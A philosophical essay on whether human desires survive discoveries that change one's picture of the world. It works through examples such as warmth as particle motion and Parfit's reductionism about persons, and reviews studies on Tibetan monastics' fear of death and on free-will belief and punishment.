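Yet people who study physics keep functioning. Dai's explanation is that they never fully give up the everyday picture of the world or the desires that go with it, and consult physics only for particular purposes. They therefore don't have to decide which patterns of particles count as a pain or a self. Dai doubted that this arrangement would keep working in a future where a person might have countless copies or merge with other minds.

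An obvious reply is that people who learn that apples consist of atoms have no trouble eating them. Discovering that something has parts is usually harmless, while discovering that it doesn't exist is more serious, and it may be unclear which of the two has happened. Dai thought that losing faith in God was at most a mild ontological crisis, since the believer's picture of the world loses one item and otherwise stays much the same. But that item may have mattered more to her than everything else in the picture, so we can't tell how much a discovery threatens a person's desires from how much of her picture it changes.

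### A procedure with four possible results

To run the survival test after an ontology change, a person can go through five steps:

1. State the desire in the old terms, leaving out whatever she wants only as a means.
2. List the possible successors in the new picture, including the possibility that there is none.
3. Find out which features of the old object the desire depended on. She changes one feature at a time in imagination, keeps the others fixed, and sees whether she still wants the thing.
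4. Expose the desire to the new facts, repeatedly and in more than one form.
5. Compare what she wants now with the features she found in step 3, and classify the result.

It is best to do the third step before the fourth, because someone whose desire has just faded may misremember what she used to want.

The desire may turn out to be kept, moved to a successor, lost or undetermined. Suppose a medieval collector treasures a unicorn's horn for its own sake. He learns that there are no unicorns and that his horn is the tusk of a narwhal, a small Arctic whale. The result depends on what he valued about it:

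| What he valued | Result |
|---|---|
| The spiral ivory itself | Kept: it is still on his wall, and he now knows what it is |
| A relic of a marvellous animal | Moved to a successor: the unicorn is gone, but he finds the narwhal marvellous too |
| A power over every poison | Lost: nothing has that power |
| A link with a noble beast | Undetermined: a whale seems noble enough to him in some runs of the test but not in others |

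Asking whether he owns a unicorn's horn is unlikely to settle the matter quickly, because the answer depends on what the phrase means. He never owned one if it means the horn of a one-horned horse, but he does own one, a tusk, if it means the kind of thing people had been calling by that name. Philosophers of language disagree about which sort of account is right for words for natural kinds, such as animals and substances. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that such words can be read either way, depending on the conversation. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) tested how people use one such term and found elements of both accounts. It concludes that no single theory is likely to fit every term.

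The third step avoids this difficulty because it concerns what the collector wanted, not what his words meant. If he cared only about the power over poison, he doesn't have what he wanted, even if in one sense he owns a unicorn's horn.

The same applies when the meaning of a word is permanently unclear. Some philosophers have argued that if the brain contains no states with the right internal causal structure, nobody has beliefs. Papineau (1996) holds that it is indeterminate whether discovering that there are no such states would show that nobody has beliefs. But if a woman wants her friends to believe in her, and what she values is their defending her when she is out of the room, a discovery about the structure of their brains leaves her desire intact.

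The procedure can still leave a person with a choice. Smith (1989) considers what would follow if there were no valid principles of reason of the kind he thinks our concept of moral rightness requires. We could conclude that all judgements about what is right are false, or we could decide that rightness isn't everything we thought it was and revise the concept. Someone who wants to do what is right would lose the object of her desire if she took the first option, and would transfer the desire to rightness as revised if she took the second. If the third step doesn't show which features of rightness mattered to her, the result is undetermined until she decides.

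### Running the procedure on warmth

Yudkowsky uses a simpler example in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world itself to be warm, not just to feel warm, as we want our friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Suppose that Nina is one of these people.

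She first sets aside everything warmth is useful for, such as growing food, and finds that she still wants there to be warmth in rocks, rooms and seas. The successor to warmth could be the motion of the particles or the sensation of warmth. There may also be no successor, if the discovery has shown that warmth does not exist.

Then she varies the features. She imagines a sunlit rock on a planet that nobody will ever visit, and is still glad that it is warm, so the sensation can't be all she wanted. Next she imagines a rock that feels warm to everyone but would never melt ice. It strikes her as a trick, so her desire depends partly on what warmth does. Finally she imagines that warmth does everything it has always done but turns out to consist of something else. This is harder to judge, because she has never thought about it. Yudkowsky suggests thinking of a sock, which nobody thinks is unreal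 just because it consists of threads.

Nina keeps her desire after studying the new facts, because she finds in them what she cared about. Heat moves from a hot thing to a cold one when fast particles bump into slower ones and speed them up. Ice melts when its molecules vibrate fast enough to break the bonds between them. The rock on the distant planet is as warm as it was before the discovery.

The answer would be less simple if she had always valued the "heat" of chili peppers together with the heat of fireplaces. Yudkowsky says she might come to recognise two kinds of valuable warmth, or the discovery might change how she feels about one of them. The procedure can then give two results for a single desire, which might be kept for fireplaces but undetermined for peppers.

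Nina might also find that she wanted warmth only if it was basic, with nothing underneath it. In that case, what she wanted does not exist, and the procedure should classify her desire as lost. Someone could have such a desire even if, as Yudkowsky thinks, it would be silly to demand that the universe match our inborn way of picturing it.

### False loss and false survival

The fourth step can go wrong in two ways. In false loss, a desire fades although nothing the person valued has gone. Nina pictures a swarm of tiny particles, and however fast she makes them move, she feels nothing for the image. She concludes that there was never any warmth to love. Yudkowsky explains that our emotions respond automatically to the picture of the world we are born with, not to one we learned from physics. Velleman's point about words, images and figures applies here too, since the swarm and the sunlit rock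 are two ways of representing the same thing. Brandt's definition would count Nina's desire as irrational if it really did fade. The third step shows the mistake, because every feature she cared about is still there.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to imagine the sensation of warmth whenever we picture the particles. He denies that this is self-deception, since the particles' motion really is heat. He is right, but the exercise looks a lot like conditioning, and Nina could probably learn to feel just as warmly about electric currents. So she should use it only after she has identified the right successor on other grounds, because the feeling it produces isn't evidence that she chose correctly.

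In false survival, a desire persists only because the person's feelings still respond to the old picture. Nina's brother Otto was taught that heat is a fluid called caloric, and he came to treasure the fluid for its own sake. He now accepts the new physics and can explain it correctly, but he says he loves caloric as much as ever. Whenever he checks whether he still loves it, he pictures the fluid. In *Science-informed normativity*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a person who says that he no longer considers "souls" a meaningful concept but still values people's souls. Ngo expects most of us to call this irrational.

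Even if Dai is right that people keep the everyday picture and merely add some physics to it, it doesn't follow that all our ordinary desires survive falsely. Someone who wants an apple and pictures a smooth red fruit is using the everyday picture, but it doesn't mislead her about what she will get. Otto's picture of heat as a fluid does mislead him, as we can see from a choice where the two pictures have different implications. If heat is a fluid, rubbing one's hands together only releases some that was already there, whereas if heat is motion, rubbing makes more of it. If Otto wants people to stop rubbing their hands in case they use up the supply, his desire still depends on picturing heat as a fluid.

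Brandt's call for vividness can prevent only one of the two errors. Otto's old desire will not change if he can recite a fact but never pictures it, yet a vivid image of particles makes false loss more likely. A better exercise is to take one scene, such as a hot bath, and switch between the two descriptions until it is clear which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Nina can then feel the warmth of the water and know what it consists of, and Otto will find nothing in the second description that corresponds to his fluid.

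### Carrying the value over by default

Yudkowsky himself holds that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. He calls this "rescuing the utility function", and it doesn't involve testing the desire, at least to begin with. The default spares Nina from false loss because it doesn't depend on how she reacts to the image of the particles.

He argues that the statement "there is really no such thing as heat" only appears to be a scientific discovery. Science has shown that heat isn't basic, but the conclusion that we shouldn't care about heat unless it is basic also requires a claim about value.

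Consistency doesn't settle whether to accept that claim. Yudkowsky compares three agents. One is confused about warmth and wants to stop being confused. Another has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third values heat while understanding it as disordered motion. The second and third are equally consistent and content, so the confused agent can't choose between them just by wanting to be consistent. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the confused agent's remaining intuitions, which he thinks favour keeping the value. He admits that this wouldn't persuade the second agent, but points out that arguments for giving up warmth wouldn't persuade the third either.

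This counts against the survival test as well. Nina may be at peace whether her desire fades or persists, and her peace of mind would not show that she had ended up with the right desires.

But the default can lead to a different mistake, because it doesn't specify which facts about Y the value should transfer to. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Suppose Nina starts to think of warmth simply as disordered motion. The inside of a star has far more of that than a summer afternoon, so she might begin to prefer the star. She has carried her value over to what warmth consists of, but now wants something that never appealed to her before. To see the mistake, she needs to remember what she liked about warm rocks and warm seas, which is the purpose of the third step.

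The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued, seemingly to the contrary, that if one fact consists in certain others, only those others can matter. As Hidalgo (2024) explains in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, Mark Johnston objected that if all facts consist in facts about particles, and particles do not matter in themselves, this principle implies that nothing matters. Johnston proposed that a thing can have a value that isn't simply the sum of its parts' values. For example, a painting can be valuable in its own right even though the paint and canvas are not.

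Parfit responded by limiting his principle to cases where the connection is conceptual. A copse, for example, just is a small group of trees, so anyone who knows all about the trees already knows about the copse. But we could know everything about the particles that make up a man called Sam and still have things to learn about him. Heat seems to be more like Sam than like the copse, since people understood the word "heat" long before anyone connected it with particles. Parfit's narrower principle therefore does not undermine Nina's love of warmth. Hidalgo thinks that Parfit's response fails for the case Parfit most cared about, personal identity, because Parfit rejected souls partly for lack of evidence and not just by analysing concepts.

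Johnston's example of the painting also helps explain false loss. Nina was looking for something to love in the particles themselves, but no single particle is warm.

### How far back to go

Otto needs more than the default, because heat does not consist of caloric. Yudkowsky recommends that someone like him go back to the feeling he had about warmth before he learned the false theory, and carry that feeling over. It would be absurd for Otto to instead transfer his affection to the closest thing to caloric, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity.

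Yudkowsky applies the same idea to a person who thinks goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. She could despair, look for the nearest thing to a God, or return to the feelings and intuitions she had before she adopted the theory. Each response is consistent, but he expects a confused person to find the last one most appealing.

It is hard to say how far back to go. Yudkowsky notes that some of the values we most prize are explicit principles that people reached partly through factual mistakes. His example is the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God, which seems to have helped opposition to slavery develop. Going back to the feelings people had before that belief might undo the opposition too. He leaves open which principles to keep.

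The third step gives a partial answer. A person can imagine that there are no souls and ask whether slavery would then seem acceptable. For most people today it would not, so their opposition no longer depends on the belief that once supported it. Shope made a similar point about desires that begin badly and later gain better support. But if a person has built her whole outlook around a belief, she may be unable to imagine its absence well enough to trust the answer.

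### What a person would value if she had always known

Yudkowsky also suggests a substitute for the test, which is to ask what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that you should be upset about it. A child who always knew that heat was disordered motion would probably love a warm day as much as anyone. Asking this is a good way to correct false loss because it removes the shock of the discovery and the strangeness of the new picture.

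It is less reliable as a way to decide which desires to keep, because it can lead back to the conditional fallacy. If Ruth had always known who the murderer was, she would never have been curious. Similarly, if the collector had always known that there were no unicorns, he might never have bought a horn, yet he may be right to go on loving the ivory.

Growing up with a fact also changes a person in ways that have nothing to do with the fact. Yudkowsky stipulates that nobody has told this person to despair, but somebody may have told her not to worry, and children can learn to take almost anything for granted. A child in a slave-owning family might always have known how much slaves suffer but learned from her parents not to mind. Her calm would be a result of her upbringing and would not show that the suffering was unimportant.

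### Ngo's doubts and the reply

Ngo suspects that few human values would survive a much better understanding of the world. On his account, our values grew out of rough rules for satisfying inborn drives that evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Such rules tend to rely on messy concepts. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may find it hard to keep disapproving after learning that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Ngo worries that even happiness may not make much sense once we fully understand minds.

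The betting example is weaker than it looks. Even if every action is a bet in the broad sense, playing roulette still differs from buying groceries in how much a person risks and what she can expect to get. If those differences were what she objected to, she keeps her value.

Ngo has a better argument in *Science-informed normativity*, where he points out that there may be more than one reasonable way to carry a value over to a new picture of the world. Suppose two people refuse to coerce others, even when they suffer greatly for it, and both then come to think of the mind as a group of parts that want different things. One keeps using guilt to make himself work, because he objects only to coercing other people. The other decides that guilt is coercion too, and stops using it. They began with very similar values and neither has made an obvious mistake, so the original value left at least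 the question of guilt open.

Better understanding can also bring people's values closer together. In another of Ngo's examples, an egoist accepts Parfit's view that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. He starts to give some weight to people who are only partly him, so his values move a little closer to those of someone who cares about everyone's pleasure. How often discoveries lead to agreement is therefore an open question. Ngo adds that our standards for a "reasonable" change may shift too, because they rely on concepts, such as belief and value, that we may also have to revise.

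Some of Ngo's readers replied that discoveries never destroy real values. If the thing we valued exists in some form, we can redescribe it. If it doesn't, perhaps we really valued something that went with it, such as the sense of purpose that a believer got from her faith, or perhaps we wanted it only as a means. One reader compared the believer to a boy who comes home expecting a cake and finds that his mother was too busy to bake one. The world contains less of what the boy wants, but his values haven't changed.

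The cake example shows that "lost" is ambiguous, because a desire can lose its object without going away. The collector may go on wishing that something had power over every poison, which isn't irrational as long as he doesn't expect to find it. False survival occurs only when someone treats the missing thing as if it were still there.

The reply goes too far, though, when its defenders suggest that real values just are the ones that survive changes in our picture of the world. That makes it true by definition that real values survive, so no discovery could count against the claim. Hubin's treatment of disappointment has the same problem.

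The reply is not circular if we can identify real values before the discovery. Suppose the third step shows that a believer wants to serve God for its own sake, and that no sense of purpose would make up for God's absence. We can then predict that no substitute will satisfy her. If she later drops the desire and happily takes up charity work, either the third step gave the wrong result or she has lost a real value. The reply gives no reason to rule out the second explanation.

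### Whether it is still the same value

A desire may not be the same value as before, even if it survives exposure to the facts and the person is not deceived about what exists. When Nina came to prefer the inside of a star, she might have rated her love of warmth as highly as she used to. Measuring how strongly she feels would not reveal that what she loved had changed.

Medieval Christians valued human beings, whom they believed to have immortal souls, and most people without that belief value human beings too. One participant in the debate over Ngo's argument denied that the same value survived the change in belief. On this view, the earlier people never gave up their idea of a human being, but were replaced by others who used the term for a different idea. The same could happen within one life, since a devout woman might not accept her later, unbelieving self as her successor.

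The unbeliever may reply that nothing important has changed, and that religion teaches people to dread losing their faith. Like Clare's informed selves, the two women disagree from different points of view, and neither is obviously entitled to settle the matter. But we can compare what they would choose and why. If both would risk their lives for a stranger because the stranger is frightened and in pain, they have a good deal in common, whatever they think about souls. If the believer would do it only because the stranger's soul might be damned, the unbeliever does not share her reason.

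That suggests a better criterion than survival. A value is the same if the person would make the same choices, because of the same features of the options, wherever the old and new pictures both describe those options. Yudkowsky's principle includes the requirement about choices, since someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is. The requirement about features is needed because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Otto and Nina might both light the stove, he to bring caloric into the room and she to warm it. Sobel's question of whether a desire is genuinely for its object also depends on such features, not on how long the desire lasts.

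On this criterion, a value can stay the same during a false loss, in which the feeling fades for a while but the person would still choose as before once she understood the two descriptions together. A value can also change while the feeling stays just as strong.

Some cases have no counterpart in the old picture of the world. Gas very high in the atmosphere is extremely hot by a physicist's definition, because its particles move fast, but it has too few particles to warm a hand. Nina's old idea of warmth included both the motion of the particles and what a hand would feel, and she had never had to separate them. She had no earlier preference about this gas, so she can decide to value it or ignore it without departing from what she valued before.

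## Two worked tests: fear of death and the wish to punish

Nina and Otto are imaginary, and we stipulated how physics affects their feelings about heat. We also have evidence about two real desires that a discovery about the mind might undermine. The fear of death may rest on a mistake if nobody has a lasting self, and so may the wish to see wrongdoers suffer if every choice has prior causes. Some people have accepted these claims, and experimenters have tried to persuade others of them.

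### Parfit's consolation

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended a reductionist view of persons, on which a person's continued existence just consists in other facts, such as the survival of her brain and the connections between her earlier and later experiences. There is no further fact, such as the survival of a soul, that makes her the same person. Parfit recalled that while he believed in a further fact, his life "seemed like a glass tunnel", through which he was moving faster every year towards darkness. When he changed his view, he wrote, the walls disappeared. He found the new view "liberating, and consoling", and became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's.

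In one of his arguments, given in Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients wake up psychologically continuous with him. They are two different people, so they can't both be Parfit, and neither has a better claim to be him. He concluded that he would cease to exist. Yet his relation to each patient would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival, so identity itself can't be what matters. Like Nina's imaginary rocks, the case changes one feature and keeps the others fixed.

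A woman testing her own fear of death would first set aside the pain of dying, the children she would leave and the work she would not finish. If she still dreads not existing, the effect of Parfit's view depends on which loss she dreads. She may fear losing the further fact, which on his view she never had. But death also ends the connections between her present experiences and any later ones, and his view offers no reassurance if she dreads that.

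Parfit was reassured when he redescribed his death as the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones. "That does not seem so bad", he told the interviewer. But both descriptions are of the same event, and he also held that what matters is reality, not how we describe it. If the new wording alone consoled him, his relief was a false loss, like Nina's when she felt nothing for a swarm of particles. Parfit could reply that the old wording involved a false belief. He thought that even people who reject souls still assume that "Will that person be me?" must have a yes-or-no answer, and that only something like a soul could justify this assumption.

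Parfit's report can't settle the matter, partly because he held another unusual belief that might have consoled him. He was inclined to think the passage of time is an illusion, and that someone who cared equally about past and future experiences would not mind having nothing left to look forward to. He may also have expected only limited relief. In a passage Velleman quotes in *So It Goes*, Parfit wrote of fear "not of near but of distant death".

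### Monastics who deny the self

Tibetan Buddhism goes further than Parfit, who accepted that persons exist. It teaches that the self is an illusion and that people fear death only because they believe in a lasting self. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people who accept this teaching fear death less. The study compared Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. The researchers also asked 30 senior monastic scholars how a good Buddhist *ought* to answer.

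Participants rated how connected they would be to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They ticked the thoughts on a checklist that reassured them about death, including the thought that no self stays the same over time. They also completed a 31-item questionnaire about what frightened them about dying in a year's time. It had separate items for the effect on family, punishment in the hereafter and the "loss and destruction of the self", so the researchers could isolate the fear of annihilation much as Brandt isolated intrinsic desires.

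In another task, people imagined that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could let a stranger with the same disease have it instead. The researchers varied how much extra life the stranger would get, from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Reassured by the absence of a self | Fear of annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
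|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 95% | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 45% | 3.0 | Not tested |
| Bhutanese | 52 | 75% | 3.6 | Not tested |
| Hindus | 57 | 67% | 3.3 | 34% |
| Americans (Christian / non-religious) | 79 (all) | 0% / 9% | 3.1 / 3.3 | 26% / 31% |
| Scholars' ideal | Not reported | 90% | 2.2 | Not reported |

Sixty monastics answered the questions about connectedness and reassurance, 300 completed the fear questionnaire and 240 did the medicine task. They denied the self more firmly than any other group, and all of them rated their connectedness to themselves in five years at zero. They were also by far the most afraid of annihilation, the opposite of what Nichols and colleagues had predicted. On the questionnaire as a whole, the monastics were no more afraid than most other groups, so the difference seems specific to annihilation. Their belief in an afterlife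 was no weaker than that of the other religious groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (2014), also reported effects that were "not always expected".

The monastics' high fear scores could also come from misreading the questionnaire. Its scale ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics read the scale backwards, their average should have been 2.26 instead of 5.74, almost exactly the scholars' ideal of 2.23. But lay Tibetans don't seem to have misread it, and the monastics also seemed unusually keen to go on living in the medicine task, which did not use the scale. The researchers point out that the monastics may have had other motives in that task, such as a belief that a monastic life does more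 good than a stranger's.

### Whether the fear passed

On Brandt's definition, the monastics' fear is rational if more exposure to the facts would not remove it. They have heard the facts, and almost all of them use the doctrine to reassure themselves. But Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics have not fully absorbed it, because when someone remembers her first kiss, it seems to have happened to *her*, however much she has changed. Even revered Buddhist teachers write about their pasts this way. In his autobiography, Milarepa describes finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags, and he plainly grieves over it as something that happened to him.

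This explanation fits the view of Buddhist philosophers that reflection can remove a belief in the self acquired from religious or philosophical doctrine, but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate sense of being a self. None of the participants were long-term meditators. In the Cogito interview, Parfit likewise said that monks meditate to internalise a truth that is very hard to believe, so that it can affect their emotions.

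If we explain every monastic's fear by saying that he has not absorbed the doctrine, no amount of fear could count against the claim that absorbing it removes fear. Sennett made the same complaint about saying that an alcoholic has not really appreciated the facts. To test the claim, we would need a sign of absorption other than the absence of fear, such as whether a person's memories still seem to be about *him*.

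Poor absorption also doesn't explain why the monastics were *more* afraid than everyone else. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine may have removed their sense of continuing from one life to the next, but not their sense of continuing within this life. Death would then look like the end of the only self they can feel. If that is right, a half-absorbed fact can strengthen a fear even if fully absorbing it would remove the fear, and someone who stopped Brandt's test halfway would get the wrong answer.

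The fear may instead be a habit that no doctrine can change. Among the Hindus and Americans, older people were less afraid of annihilation, but age made no reliable difference among the monastics. If ordinary religious training gradually reduced the fear, we might expect older monastics to be less afraid. But age is only a rough guide to years of training, and the researchers compared existing groups instead of assigning people to monasteries at random. People who are especially afraid of death may be more likely to become monastics.

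| Item | Record for the fear of death |
|---|---|
| Desire | Not to be annihilated, leaving aside pain, family and unfinished plans |
| Facts | No lasting self underlies a person's life |
| Presentation | Philosophical argument for Parfit; religious training without long-term meditation for the monastics |
| Result | Parfit reports relief, but the monastics are more afraid than other groups. Undetermined |
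| Rival readings | They dread the end of connected experience, which the facts leave in place; the fear is a habit; they have not absorbed the facts; frightened people join monasteries |
| What would decide | Randomly assign novices to years of meditation on the absence of a self or on something else. Track their fear, and whether their memories still seem to be about them |

If the novices' memories stopped seeming to be about them and they were still afraid, poor absorption would no longer be a plausible explanation. We could ask them about Parfit's divided brain to find out whether their fear is a habit or a dread of the end of connected experience. Someone with only that dread should not fear the operation, since both resulting people would have experiences connected to hers.

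### The wish to punish for its own sake

People usually have several reasons for wanting to punish a criminal, such as protecting the public and deterring others. Retributive punishment is punishment that someone is supposed to deserve whether or not it does any good. Shariff, Greene and colleagues used an invented case to isolate the wish for retributive punishment in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014). A man has beaten another man to death. He will have two years of treatment that is almost certain to rehabilitate him, and the prosecution and defence agree that keeping him locked up afterwards would deter nobody else. Participants recommended a further sentence on a seven-point scale, from no prison (1) to life without parole (7).

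In one experiment, 46 students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick and then recommended a prison sentence on a scale where 3 meant five years and 4 meant ten. Half read a passage that rejected free will and described human behaviour as mechanical, and the others read one on a different subject. The average recommendation was 2.91 after the passage against free will and 3.96 after the other (d = 0.82, a large effect), so Crick's argument seemed to cut the sentence roughly in half.

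In another experiment, 88 students read popular-science articles that did not mention free will. Those who read about brain research suggesting that actions have mechanical causes recommended shorter sentences than those who read about nuclear power and headache remedies (3.10 against 3.83). They also blamed the offender slightly less.

The study closest to Brandt's call for repetition followed students through a ten-week neuroscience course. Their average recommended punishment fell from 3.41 to 2.91. But it also fell among geography students, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the difference between the two changes was not significant. The neuroscience students who felt they had learned most about the brain became more lenient, but those with the best grades did not. So it is unclear whether learning facts about the brain made students more lenient.

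Brandt would also have objected to the use of a passage by Crick, since Brandt's procedure excluded the influence of other people's prestige. Shariff and colleagues call the passage "quite opinionated" and mention that Crick was a Nobel laureate.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments that had tried to change people's belief in free will, including 95 unpublished ones. Jonathan Schooler co-wrote both this analysis and the 2014 paper. The experiments did weaken the belief, by 0.29 of a standard deviation. In the nine that measured punishment, punishment fell by 0.15 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.07). Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects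 reduced the estimate to zero, although the correction is not very reliable with so few studies.

The failed replications they list include one by Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), who found no effect on blame or punishment. Other behaviour has been just as hard to change. People tend to slow down after making an error, and an early experiment found that reading Crick reduced this slowing. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* repeated that experiment and found that the passage changed what participants said about free will but not how much they slowed down.

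In *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues gave the Crick passages to 87 German judges. The judges who read the argument against free will believed in free will less than the others, but they recommended almost the same sentences for ten realistic crimes, averaging 110 months compared with 115 for the others. The statistical evidence for no effect was weak. The judges also had far more experience of private law than of criminal law, and may have followed the usual sentences. Realistic crimes leave a judge with plenty of other reasons to punish, unlike the invented case of the rehabilitated killer.

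These experiments barely changed what people believed, so they don't show that the wish to punish survives the facts. In Shariff and colleagues' survey of 244 Americans, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger supported retribution 0.24 standard deviations more. If the belief causes all of that difference, a text that weakens it by 0.29 standard deviations should reduce support for retribution by 0.29 × 0.24, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. By the same calculation, the original result looks suspiciously large for one short passage.

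The change in belief also seems to fade within a single session, since it was larger when researchers measured it immediately (0.38) than after another task (0.21). It was larger, too, when participants had to summarise or rewrite the message straight away. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure, which Brandt required, would change how people behave.

### Particular causes and lasting conviction

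Crick's passage concerns people in general. Facts about how a particular offender came to act as he did may have more influence. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, describe an experiment by Gill and Cerce in which learning about an office bully's difficult past made participants less punitive towards him. Thomaidou (2024) found that judges were least punitive towards a hypothetical defendant with a genetic disorder. But a disorder might suggest that the defendant had less control than other people, and a difficult past invites sympathy, so neither result shows that prior causes alone made the difference.

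Long-standing beliefs are another source of evidence. Walton and colleagues surveyed 8,917 people about minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change or driving away after denting a parked car. Those who believed more strongly in free will thought the wrongdoers deserved more punishment. The difference was small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of belief, and the survey doesn't show which attitude came first. *A meta-analysis of many studies shows no long-term consequences* (2022), from Why Evolution Is True, includes a personal report like Parfit's, in which the writer credits giving up belief in free will with more empathy and less desire for retribution.

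The sentence someone recommends is an indirect measure of their wish to punish. A judge might stop wanting an offender to suffer and still impose the usual term, or might keep wanting it and choose not to act on it. Hatred is closer to what Brandt wanted to test, and Walton and colleagues report that in their own earlier experiments, weakening belief in free will reduced hatred and increased forgiveness without necessarily making people hold wrongdoers less accountable.

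The sentencing experiments also gave participants the facts without first establishing what each person's wish to punish depended on. Some people think an offender deserves to suffer because he chose to do wrong, whatever caused the choice, so the facts have no bearing on their wish. The facts are relevant to people who think he deserves it only if nothing before the choice settled what he would do. An average over both groups can't show how either responded.

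| Item | Record for the wish to punish |
|---|---|
| Desire | That a wrongdoer suffer, even if it protects and deters nobody |
| Facts | The wrongdoer's choice had prior causes |
| Presentation | Usually one short text, sometimes by a famous scientist; in one study, a ten-week course |
| Result | Shorter sentences in the early experiments, but no reliable effect across later ones. Undetermined |
| Rival readings | The texts hardly changed the belief; sentences are a poor measure of the wish; for some people the wish never depended on the absence of prior causes |
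| What would decide | Ask people beforehand what their wish depends on. Then randomly assign them to weeks of detailed case histories or to an unrelated course, and measure belief, hatred and sentences up to two months later |

If the wish faded mainly in people who had said that prior causes mattered, they would probably be responding to the fact. Sympathy would be a more likely explanation if the wish faded equally in everyone.

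### Survival without approval, loss without refutation

The monastics' fear of death has persisted through much longer exposure to the relevant facts than the students' wish to punish has had. But almost all of the monastics regard the absence of a self as a reason not to be afraid, so it would be strange to tell them that their fear must be reasonable because the doctrine has not removed it. Parfit gives a more ordinary example in the Cogito interview. He sometimes wanted to kick his car, although he knew it didn't deserve it. This reminded him that his anger at people might be irrational too, and he thought that refusing to endorse anger helps to make it weaker and shorter. By Brandt's definition, his anger at the car would be rational if knowing the facts didn't remove it, as with the alcoholic's craving.

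Losing a desire after learning a fact doesn't refute the desire either. The students who read Crick may have become more lenient out of deference to a famous scientist, and Parfit may have been responding to a less frightening description of the same death. One way to test whether the fact caused the change is to see whether other attitudes that depend on the same supposed fact also change. If prior causes mean that nobody deserves punishment, they also mean that nobody deserves gratitude. A student who wants to spare the killer but still thinks that a rescuer deserves thanks has probably not been moved by the fact about causes. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues list three experiments, all from one paper, in which texts against free will affected gratitude, but they had too few results to combine.

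Parfit's report does better on this check. If there is no further fact, his own future is less special than he had thought, and he says he came to care less about the rest of his life and more about other people's lives. That suggests he was responding to the content of his view and not only to a soothing description. The monastics' answers to the medicine task show no such change, although their doctrine gives them at least as much reason to care about the stranger as Parfit had to care about other people.
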